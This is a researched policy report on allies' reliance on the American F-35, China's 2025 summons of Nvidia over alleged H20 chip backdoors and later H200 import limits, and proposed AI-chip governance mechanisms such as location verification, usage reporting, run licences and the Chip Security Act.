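The remark mattered because the president justified the weakening by saying that allies might one day become hostile, while his officials were telling the same allies that they could rely on American support. It is not evidence of a hidden function in the F-35. Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, told Forces News that allies might lack confidence in the F-47 and hold off ordering it. His forecast is reasonable, but the jet was not on sale, so no buyer has yet had to decide whether to order it.

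### Why a worried buyer may still buy

Europe does not make a jet comparable to the F-35. The Gripen, Typhoon and Rafale are capable fighters, but they lack its stealth, so modern air defences could detect them more easily. Navies with small carriers have even fewer alternatives. Spain's ship *Juan Carlos I* flies ageing Harrier jump jets, and the F-35B is the only fighter in production that could replace them. Spain has ruled it out, so it may lose the ability to fly fighters from the ship.

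NATO's nuclear arrangements also favour the F-35. Germany wants the jet so that it can carry American nuclear bombs stored on German soil, and Britain wants its 12 F-35As for the same NATO mission. The United States keeps custody of those bombs and its president must authorise their use, so a more independent aircraft would add little independence to that mission. Outside the nuclear mission, allies that fly the same jet can train together, exchange data easily and help each other with repairs.

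Money already spent is in principle a weaker reason to keep an order, since a government should compare only future costs and benefits, but in practice it also has to ask how much it would get back. Switzerland had sent the United States nearly 500 million francs for F-35s ahead of schedule, according to *Schweiz hat USA vorzeitig 500 Millionen Franken für F-35 überwiesen* (Meier, 2026). Turkey's long claim for repayment suggests that a buyer who leaves could wait years for a settlement. Cancelling would also leave the air force short of jets as its old ones wore out while it waited for another manufacturer to deliver.

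Some governments buy American weapons partly to keep the United States interested in defending them. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional defence specialist, told Dazio and Copp, "You're not just buying an airplane, you're buying a relationship with the United States." The Netherlands and Norway voiced support for the programme in March 2025, when doubts about it were greatest.

This is a gamble, because a purchase creates no duty to defend the buyer. It makes most sense for the countries Justin Bronk had in mind, which could not fight a major war without American help, whichever jets they flew. For Denmark, the reasoning holds against Russia but not in a dispute over Greenland, where the United States itself is the threat. Denmark appears to have judged that its need for the jets against Russia outweighed its fear of losing them in a dispute with the United States.

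### The European alternatives

Buying a European jet does not remove American influence. Saab's Gripen E has an American engine, General Electric's F414, so Saab needs US government permission to export the jet, and a customer would need American engine parts for decades. The proposed workshop in Mississauga would let Canada overhaul engines at home, but Canada would still depend on American suppliers unless the workshop could also make the parts.

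The Rafale and the Typhoon have European engines and are less exposed, but some European weapons also contain American parts. In 2018 France's defence minister acknowledged that Washington was blocking the sale of Scalp cruise missiles for Egypt's Rafales because they contained an American part. The European maker could redesign such a part, but that takes time. European suppliers also keep leverage over their buyers, as France did by refusing to share the Rafale's code with India.

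The best argument for the alternatives is therefore that they leave Washington with fewer things to withhold. An American cut-off would still hurt a Gripen operator, but Sweden would keep supplying software and threat data. Buying European weapons also keeps factories and engineers in Europe. Saab has promised to buy Gripen components from a Portuguese company, Vangest, and its Brazilian partner Embraer already maintains aircraft in Portugal. David Jordan of King's College London told Dazio and Copp that European industry could build what the continent needs within a decade if governments pooled their money, which they have often failed to do.

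In July 2026, Canada announced a decision on Britain, Italy and Japan's Global Combat Air Programme. McDougall (2026), in *Canada’s GCAP decision is about relationships, not the F-35*, interprets the decision as being about ties between middle powers, a theme the defence minister also raised. The timetable supports this interpretation. The partners want their jet in service in 2035, which is too late to replace Canada's current fighters, so the programme does not compete with the F-35s under review.

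Buyers have moved away from American suppliers more readily where they had a good substitute. In March 2025 Canada chose an Australian early-warning radar worth C$6 billion. In July 2026 ten NATO countries picked Saab's GlobalEye to replace the alliance's old American surveillance planes, though at the same event four countries announced they would buy up to five American Triton drones. Distrust was not the only reason for choosing GlobalEye, since NATO had earlier chosen an American aircraft and dropped it after the United States pulled out of that project.

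### Foreign buyers in the ten-year production plan

Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon still expect to sell many F-35s abroad. On 22 October 2026 they announced a framework agreement for ten years of production. The agreement's figure of at least 850 jets covers only the American armed forces, and foreign orders are additional (Satam, 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin Reach 10-Year Framework Agreement for 850 F-35s*). The announcement did not include a number for foreign orders.

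Ten annual batches of 156 jets would make 1,560, leaving at most 710, or about 45 per cent, for other countries. This is a rough upper limit on what the factory could supply, not the number of jets foreign governments have agreed to buy. The agreement is not yet a contract. Congress must still approve the money, and the two sides must negotiate the final numbers and prices.

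## Why did China summon Nvidia over the H20?

The CAC, China's internet regulator, said it summoned Nvidia because the H20 might contain backdoors. American proposals to build tracking into chips made the worry reasonable, but the CAC has published no technical evidence that the H20 has such a function. China's later decisions look more like support for its own chipmakers. In 2026 the government let a few companies import a much faster Nvidia chip of the same generation, after saying that buyers would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs.

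### A chip designed around the export rules

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the limits in American export rules. The Commerce Department scores an AI chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Under the rules of October 2023, Nvidia needed a licence to sell China a chip that scored 4,800 or more, and a lighter control covered many chips that scored at least 2,400. The H20 performs about 296 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so it scores 296 × 8 = 2,368. Nvidia could not sell China the H100, a chip of the same generation, which scores nearly 16,000.

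The score doesn't include memory, which was the H20's strength. The chip can read about four terabytes per second from its memory, slightly more than the original H100. A chatbot has to reread much of its model from memory for each word it writes, so a chip with fast memory can run one well even if it calculates slowly. The H20 was therefore poor for training a large model but good for running one. In July 2025, a group of Democratic senators complained that chips like the H20 gave China capabilities that its own chips could not, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

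### From the April ban to the July summons

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025. Some American legislators also worried about smuggling and wanted a way to locate chips after export. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's products already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster also wanted regulators to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. On 15 May he and seven other House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which focused on location checks, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

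Washington lifted the block on the H20 in mid-July. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips in China and ordered 300,000 from TSMC, its Taiwanese manufacturer, according to *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

On 15 July, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended the sales on CNBC, saying that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". He also called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The Financial Times later reported that some Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after Lutnick and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, played down the chip's quality and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth.

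On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and use special signals to control devices remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips and operating systems. Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended that officials explore location checks on advanced chips. Geopolitechs considers these American plans the main reason the CAC acted. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) also places the 31 July summons in the context of Foster's proposals and the Action Plan.

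### The regulator's wording

The CAC began its statement by saying that Nvidia's chips had recently been "exposed for having serious security issues" (Geopolitechs' translation), but did not say who had exposed them. Xinhua, the state news agency, used a milder word in its English report, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), calling the risks "alleged".

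The CAC then cited calls by American lawmakers for "tracking and positioning" functions in advanced chips sold abroad. It said unnamed American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was mature. It told the company to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in H20s sold in China and to hand over supporting material.

The CAC did not say that the H20 could report its location or shut down on command. A company can master a technology without putting it in a particular product, and a lawmaker's call for a new function suggests that chips do not yet have it in the required form. The unnamed experts the CAC cited may have been the ones who spoke to Reuters in May. If so, the CAC probably overstated what they said. Reuters reported that they agreed much of the tracking technology was already in the chips, whereas Foster still hoped to require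 a function that would block unlicensed chips from starting.

The summons was a mild step in itself. Chinese regulators can call in a company to discuss a security risk, and Chinese law does not normally treat this as a penalty. Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company under the relevant provisions at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a negligible sum for Nvidia.

A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more dangerous for Nvidia than the summons. In 2023 the CAC reviewed Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and failed the company just over seven weeks after opening the review. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. Chinese buyers knew this when the CAC summoned Nvidia, although the CAC did not announce a review at the time.

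The CAC asked Nvidia for proof but still has not published any technical evidence, such as an unexplained message sent by an H20 or a command that disables one. Chinese companies had been running the chip since 2024, so their engineers had plenty of time to look for a backdoor. Their failure to produce anything makes a crude backdoor less likely, but they could have missed a well-hidden one. A security service that found a backdoor might also keep quiet to study it.

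There is good evidence that American politicians wanted to track chips and that experts thought it feasible, but no public evidence that anyone has used a function inside an H20 to track the chip or shut it down.

### A tracker in the box or a function in the chip

Investigators can track a shipment without altering the chips by hiding a small battery-powered tracker in a crate or inside a server's casing. The tracker transmits its location over its own radio until the battery dies or somebody finds it. It cannot turn off the server's AI chips, and a government could plant it without telling the chips' manufacturer. A buyer can look for one by unpacking the server and taking off the cover.

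A tracking function built into a chip stays with it even if a smuggler throws away the packaging and moves the chip to another machine. The manufacturer would normally have to design the function or at least write its software, and the chip would need an outside connection to send reports. The buyer could block the connection but probably could not remove the function. If the designer also made the chip stop working when it failed a location check, the tracking function would act as a kill switch.

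A tracker in a crate would show a lot about how the United States enforces its export rules, but almost nothing about the H20. It also would not contradict Nvidia, which denied only that its chips had backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

### Pressure on Chinese buyers

Nvidia's denial did not satisfy Chinese state media. On 1 August 2025 the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, called on Nvidia for convincing proof that its chips were secure. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, said the H20 was neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe. Only the last objection concerned security, since the chip's energy use and modest performance were reasons to prefer a different one even if the H20 was secure.

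Officials also privately sent notices over several weeks advising a range of companies not to use the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). They objected most strongly to its use in government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and the government published no general ban.

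The pressure soon spread beyond the H20. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. In November Reuters reported that the government had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

In August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was discussing a successor to the H20 with the US government, which would decide whether it could be sold to China (DW's *黄仁勋闪访台积电 称新款芯片出口中国将由华盛顿定夺*). The press had reported that Nvidia was working on the B30A, a chip from the newer Blackwell generation. Chinese officials who wanted faster American chips therefore had a reason to show little enthusiasm for the H20.

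### Beijing holds back the H200

China's treatment of the H200 is a useful test of its motives. The H20 and H200 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation and share much of their design, so a backdoor in one would quite possibly be in the other. But the H200 lacks the limits that Nvidia put on the H20, and its performance score under US export rules is nearly seven times as high.

After a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The United States began to consider applications one by one in January 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It eventually approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but under the agreement they passed through the United States on their way to China, and Washington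 charged a 25 per cent tariff on them.

Beijing then kept most H200s out. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that very few had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

The Chinese government was already preparing to relax its position slightly by letting selected companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI start-up DeepSeek, buy limited numbers of H200s, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). Each company would have to explain why it needed the H200 instead of a Chinese chip. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, told Feng that Chinese chips were unlikely to make up the country's shortage of computing power in the near term.

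By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that their American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

Many of the other chips, around 600,000 H200s, were in storage in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

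On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China under licence. She said it had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter to 25 October. That would come to only $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips in the reported stockpile, and an H200 normally costs several times as much. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales that quarter, or the anonymous estimate of the stockpile was too high.

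Kress did not say why the shipments had stopped or whether they would resume. The warehouses in Hong Kong suggest that Chinese import limits were at least part of the reason, but Nvidia was also under pressure at home over its dealings with China. By early December, the company had announced no new shipments.

In 2026, Chinese media reported that Nvidia had begun requiring foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-tracking software. Caixin's *英伟达要求新云公司追踪芯片位置 合规官将向黄仁勋汇报* (2026) described the requirement as a precaution against smuggling. 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The Chinese technology site also warned readers not to mistake Fleet Intelligence for a built-in GPS locator or a remote shutdown system, a more careful distinction than the CAC had drawn in 2025.

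### Three possible motives

No Chinese official has publicly explained the H20 and H200 decisions as a single policy, so outsiders have to infer the motive from what Beijing did. The table lists three explanations and the behaviour to expect if each were true.

| Explanation | What Beijing would probably do |
|---|---|
| It feared hidden functions in the chips | Keep them out of sensitive work first, and relax only after an inspection or some other reassurance |
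| It wanted concessions from Washington | Time its moves around trade talks, and relax once it got something in return |
| It wanted to help Chinese chipmakers | Keep Nvidia out where Chinese chips could do the job, and relax where they could not |

#### Fear of hidden functions

The official advice to companies fits a real security fear. It was strictest for government and national security work, where a backdoor would do the most damage. The Ministry of State Security had also given its warning before the CAC acted, and both bodies were responding to public American plans. Members of Congress were proposing to require something similar to a backdoor, which gave a regulator reason to worry even if it had not found one.

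Later events in Washington made the fear more reasonable. In November 2026 Foster said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could carry out the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. 快科技's *芯片装追踪说关就关！美议员逼宫英伟达* (2026) reported that Foster also planned a tougher bill for 2027 that would let the authorities shut down unlicensed chips remotely. These plans were for future chips, so they are not evidence of what Nvidia had put in the H20.

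The H200 imports are harder to reconcile with a fear of hidden functions. Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import thousands of these chips, which are closely related to the H20, without announcing any inspection that cleared them. The H200s had also passed through the United States, where a suspicious buyer might fear tampering. The government could still have judged the risk acceptable for a private company training a chatbot but not for a ministry. That would be sensible, but it suggests that officials saw backdoors as a manageable risk rather than a reason to keep the chips out altogether.

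Washington's power to block sales gave China another, simpler security reason to avoid the H20. The United States blocked them in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. A Chinese company that built its products around the chip would be exposed to the next change of policy, even if an inspection proved the hardware safe. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes the Chinese government as wary of American control over the country's supply of advanced chips.

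Chinese commentators were still worried about American political pressure on Nvidia more than a year later. When the company set up a board committee on national security and export controls in November 2026, Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a research institute in Beijing, told the state-run Global Times that the committee might lead Nvidia to restrict itself (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). The newspaper has an interest in making American suppliers look unreliable, but the concern is practical for any company deciding which chips to use for the next five years.

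#### Bargaining with Washington

The timing somewhat supports the idea that Beijing was bargaining. The CAC summoned Nvidia only days after Chinese and American negotiators met in Stockholm (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). A summons is also useful in a negotiation because a regulator can follow it with a formal review or quietly drop the matter.

Beijing also had a reason to look unimpressed by the H20. Lutnick had linked the chip's return to a deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. If China had welcomed the H20, Washington could have asked for something in return. China's commerce ministry denied that the United States had lifted the ban at China's request. The CAC further reduced the H20's value as an American concession by casting doubt on the chip.

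China got a better offer a few months later, when Washington allowed sales of the much faster H200. The summons may not have contributed to that, since Huang had been lobbying Trump for months and Nvidia had its own reasons to want the sales.

Bargaining may help explain the date of the summons, but it does not explain the policy that followed. If Beijing had attacked the H20 to get a better chip, we would expect it to accept the H200. Instead, China restricted the H200 for months and then admitted it in small batches. It could have been holding out for the even faster Blackwell chips, but that would have been a large sacrifice when hundreds of thousands of H200s were apparently sitting in Hong Kong and Chinese companies were short of computing power.

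#### Support for Chinese chipmakers

China's support for its own chipmakers explains more of what happened after the summons. The American ban in April had given Huawei and other Chinese companies a chance to win H20 customers, and the chip's return threatened that. Chinese officials could keep many of those customers away from Nvidia by raising doubts about security, without banning the chip.

Lutnick's remarks gave Beijing a reason to discourage companies from buying the H20. He wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on Nvidia. Developers write programs for a particular chip's software, and Nvidia's has been the standard for years. Moving to a Huawei chip can mean rewriting and retesting a lot of code, so a company that keeps buying Nvidia has little reason to switch. If Lutnick was right that H20 sales would slow Huawei down, discouraging them could help Huawei.

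The conditions for buying the H200 are the best evidence for this explanation. The government asked companies why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, which is a question about the domestic industry's abilities, not about backdoors. It then allowed in enough chips to relieve the worst shortages but not enough for the largest buyers to abandon Chinese suppliers. Analysts told Feng that Beijing was probably trying to ease a temporary bottleneck in training advanced models while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

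The rule that kept most H200s outside the mainland also fits the aim of helping Chinese chipmakers, because it left them more of the home market while letting Chinese companies use fast American chips in foreign data centres. It would make little sense as a precaution against remote shutdown, since Washington can reach a chip in a foreign data centre more easily than one in China. It would make more sense as a protection against spying, because companies could keep their most sensitive data on computers at home.

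China could be both supporting its own chip industry and sincerely concerned about security. A government that expects the United States to cut off chips again will want a domestic supplier even if it doesn't suspect a backdoor, and it will accept slower chips for a while to get one. Nvidia therefore can't easily change the policy. It could open its designs to Chinese inspectors and satisfy them that the H20 had no hidden functions, but it could not promise that the US government would keep allowing the sales.

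## What could a governance feature do to the chip's owner?

A governance feature is a function in or around a chip that reports or limits the chip's location or use for a regulator's purposes. The proposals range from visits by an inspector to a licence that the chip needs to run. Only the licence would let the exporter disable a chip remotely. In early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require checks on where exported chips are, but not a shutdown function. One of its sponsors wants to require such a licence next.

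The table runs from the least intrusive feature to the most intrusive.

| Feature | What the exporter learns | What it can stop | If the connection fails | If the exporter stops taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are there on the day | Future sales | No effect | Chips keep running, but the owner has no fresh proof of compliance |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is when it replies | Future sales | The chip runs but cannot prove where it is | The same |
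| Reports on use | How hard the chips are working, and with what software | Future sales and perhaps support | A gap in the record | Chips keep running, but the owner may lose a monitoring service |
| Licence to run | That the chip is in use | The chip itself | The chip stops when its licence runs out | Every chip stops when its licence runs out |

### Counting chips on site

An inspector who compares the serial numbers in a data centre with the exporter's list does not have to check every chip. Suppose a company bought 10,000 chips and secretly sold 100 of them. If the inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99^300).

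Inspections work only if the chips' owner cannot prepare for them. With a month's warning, a dishonest owner might borrow back any missing chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections must therefore be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, and notes that the bill asks only for "periodic" ones.

Inspection needs no new software or outside connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, presents it as the option for data centres cut off from the internet. But an inspector also sees the building, the other equipment and perhaps the names of customers. A defence ministry might find that harder to accept than an occasional signal from its chips.

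### Timing a chip's reply

A chip inside a data centre usually can't receive GPS, and its owner could feed it a false position anyway. Location verification therefore relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and measures how long the exchange took.

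Since the signal has to travel both ways, the chip's greatest possible distance is

distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 kilometres in optical fibre. If the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds for each leg, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 1,000 kilometres if it travelled through fibre. A cautious regulator would use the larger figure, because part of the route might be a radio link, and radio waves travel through air at almost their vacuum speed. The chip is probably much closer than either limit, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delay, and every millisecond the chip spends computing its signature adds 150 kilometres to the vacuum limit.

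A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would prove that a chip was not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. Each reply places the chip within a circle around the server, so replies to several servers narrow its location to the area where the circles overlap.

The method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because anyone can delay a reply but nobody can make it arrive early. A chip in the same building as the server could wait 60 milliseconds before answering and appear to be 9,000 kilometres away. Network congestion can also slow a reply. A slow reply to a server in Beijing therefore does not show an exporter that a chip is outside China. To show that, the chip has to answer an approved server quickly enough to rule out any location in China.

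This can be a problem for honest buyers in places with few servers. A company in Nairobi whose nearest server was in Frankfurt, about 6,300 kilometres away, could not get a reply over fibre in less than 63 milliseconds. Assuming the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, that reply would show only that the chip was within 9,450 kilometres of Frankfurt, an area that includes all of mainland China. The company would need a nearer server or an inspector to show that its chip was not in China.

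A smuggled chip can keep working without responding to the location check. The exporter then knows only that the chip has stopped responding, which could also mean that it is broken, unplugged or in storage. The check locates whatever device holds the secret key, so it is reliable only if that key is well protected. Each check shows where the chip was at one moment, so the server has to repeat it.

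The two sides in Washington disagree about whether the method is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia itself has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". It also argues that the associations' demand for global tests is a trap, because nobody can run such tests without deploying the checks. The physics is sound, and the prototypes suggest that the software works. A worldwide network of trusted servers and protection against determined tampering are much less proven.

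Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia also supports the optimists, though he backs the bill and is recalling a conversation. MIT Technology Review noted that his account goes further than anything Nvidia has said in public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

### Reports on use and Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as optional software for managing large numbers of chips. The customer installs a small program on its servers. The program collects readings from the chips and sends them to a service Nvidia hosts. The readings cover power use, temperature, errors, software versions and how busy the processors and their memory are. An operator can use them to find an overheating rack or a group of chips with the wrong settings.

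The software can also indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. Press reports at the time described the location function as a timing check against Nvidia's servers. If so, it would have the same strengths and weaknesses as any other timed reply.

Nvidia says that its Fleet Intelligence software only reads data and cannot change a chip's settings or operation, which would mean it cannot shut a chip down. This is believable, because software can monitor a chip without being able to control it. But a later version could add that ability, so a cautious buyer would want to inspect each update before installing it.

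The software also can't find a chip whose owner refuses to run it, so it is better suited to helping honest companies account for their chips than to catching thieves. Nvidia's November 2026 decision to require neoclouds outside the United States to run the software makes refusal easier to notice, but smugglers are unlikely to be among the neoclouds that signed the contract.

Reports on how chips are used can reveal more about a business than reports on where they are. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run at 40 per cent of that speed for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. Together they perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. Anyone with the usage reports could work out roughly how large a training run the company had carried out, and when it had started and finished, without seeing any of its data. A rival would pay for that information, and an intelligence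 service might too.

Buyers therefore have to consider who else could obtain the readings. Nvidia is an American company, so the US government could order it to hand over the data it holds. A customer could reduce this risk by sending only the chips' identities and locations, if the exporter accepted that. A regulator looking for smuggled chips has little need to know how heavily lawful chips are used.

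### A licence the chip needs in order to run

A chip that requires a licence stops working unless the exporter keeps renewing that licence. Circuits inside the chip hold the licensing authority's public key and use it to check each licence's signature. The licence might last for a number of days or a fixed amount of computing. When it runs out, the chip stops, or perhaps slows down, until a new one arrives.

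The most important setting is the length of the licence. Suppose the owner of 10,000 chips has 30-day licences, renews each one when 15 days remain, and has spread the renewal dates evenly. If the exporter refuses all further renewals, every chip keeps working for 15 days. The owner then loses the use of about 670 chips a day and has no working chips after day 30. A large training run, which needs its chips to work together, would be disrupted from the first day of losses.

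Such an owner could have survived an interruption as long as the two-week one at Anthropic in June 2026. With one-day licences, the same interruption would have shut down the data centre almost at once. But any delay that protects an honest owner also helps a smuggler, who could run a stolen chip for up to 30 days before it stopped.

An authority could make the system work without the internet by signing a year's licences in advance and delivering them on a drive, but it then couldn't stop a stolen chip until the year was over. The embedded off-switch design described earlier instead requires repeated reauthorisation of the chip.

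A licence that the exporter can decline to renew is a kill switch, even if the scheme is public and everyone knows the expiry date. A cyberattack on the licensing authority, a lost signing key or a budget dispute that sent the authority's staff home would also prevent renewal, even if the exporter had no intention of refusing it.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the country needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

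Under the version the committee passed, exported AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose one or more kinds from several options, including on-site inspections, statements by companies that they still have their chips, and timed replies to a trusted server. The advocacy group FDD Action, in *Action Alert* (2026), describes the aim as detecting and preventing smuggling, but the required mechanisms would detect smuggling and prevent it only by making smugglers afraid of being caught.

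In June Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the bill, offered a revised text as an amendment to the defence bill. Rehman's comparison of the first two versions and Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) together show that the deadlines had become longer since 2025 and the Commerce Department's duties lighter.

| Step, counted from the day the bill becomes law | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
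|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold abroad must have a mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering to BIS | 180 days | One year | One year, but the reporting duty is optional |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms that officials consider appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

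If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the first checks would be compulsory by the end of 2027, and stronger ones might not follow until about the end of 2030. Rehman finds this far too slow and suspects industry pressure. The delay gives importers time to negotiate over the rules before they take effect.

The committee's main requirement does not call for a shutdown function, since a chip can prove where it is without being able to switch off. Under the June amendment's rules of construction, nothing in it directs the commerce secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only inside an approved area.

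That wording gives foreign buyers less protection than it seems to. The secretary would have no duty to require a kill switch, but the clause does not forbid requiring one, and another clause preserves the department's existing powers under export-control law. In the second stage, officials would have to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and could later make some of them compulsory. Making chips need a licence to run would fit that description. A court might still read the kill-switch clause as a sign that Congress did not want kill switches. Officials would also have to give priority to reducing security risks when they designed the stronger mechanisms.

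An earlier draft seems to have been stricter. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a text that prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. A prohibition would protect an importer much better than a statement that the law does not require such features.

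The June amendment's requirements would apply only to chips outside the United States, so an American data centre could use the same model of chip without any check. They would also cover transfers within a foreign country, so a German company selling used chips to another German company could need a mechanism for the chips. The secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

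Accepting company statements favours American firms. A company headquartered in the United States could vouch for chips it controls in Frankfurt, while a German competitor would first have to persuade the secretary that it was reliable, or accept inspections or timed replies. That could push European customers towards American cloud companies when many of their governments are trying to reduce their dependence on them.

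The amendment would also benefit importers in some ways. The department would have to explain how its rules fit with foreign privacy laws. It would not have to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, although, as with kill switches, the amendment does not forbid them. Officials would recommend where export controls could be relaxed for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) had already raised the possibility of "streamlined and larger shipments" to partners. But the amendment requires only recommendations, so a country could accept the checks and still not get more chips.

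A buyer could not obtain the waiver simply by objecting to the checks. The secretary could suspend the requirements only after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that existing powers had not adequately addressed competition from foreign chips outside the rules. Importers would therefore gain most from the waiver once they could buy chips elsewhere.

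### The bill's progress towards law

Supporters decided to use the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July 2026 they were trying to add three measures on exports to China, including the Chip Security Act, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). In November the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, saw growing agreement in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

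Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill. The leaders expected to release the combined text within days.

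The Chip Security Act is therefore likely to become law, but it had not done so by 4 December. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied to have a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill. The final wording matters to importers as much as the vote. Faisal describes a duty to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". This fits both the March and June versions, so it is unclear from his description whether the clause on kill switches survived the negotiations.

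### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up before he helped introduce the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America reports that his planned bill for 2027 would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.

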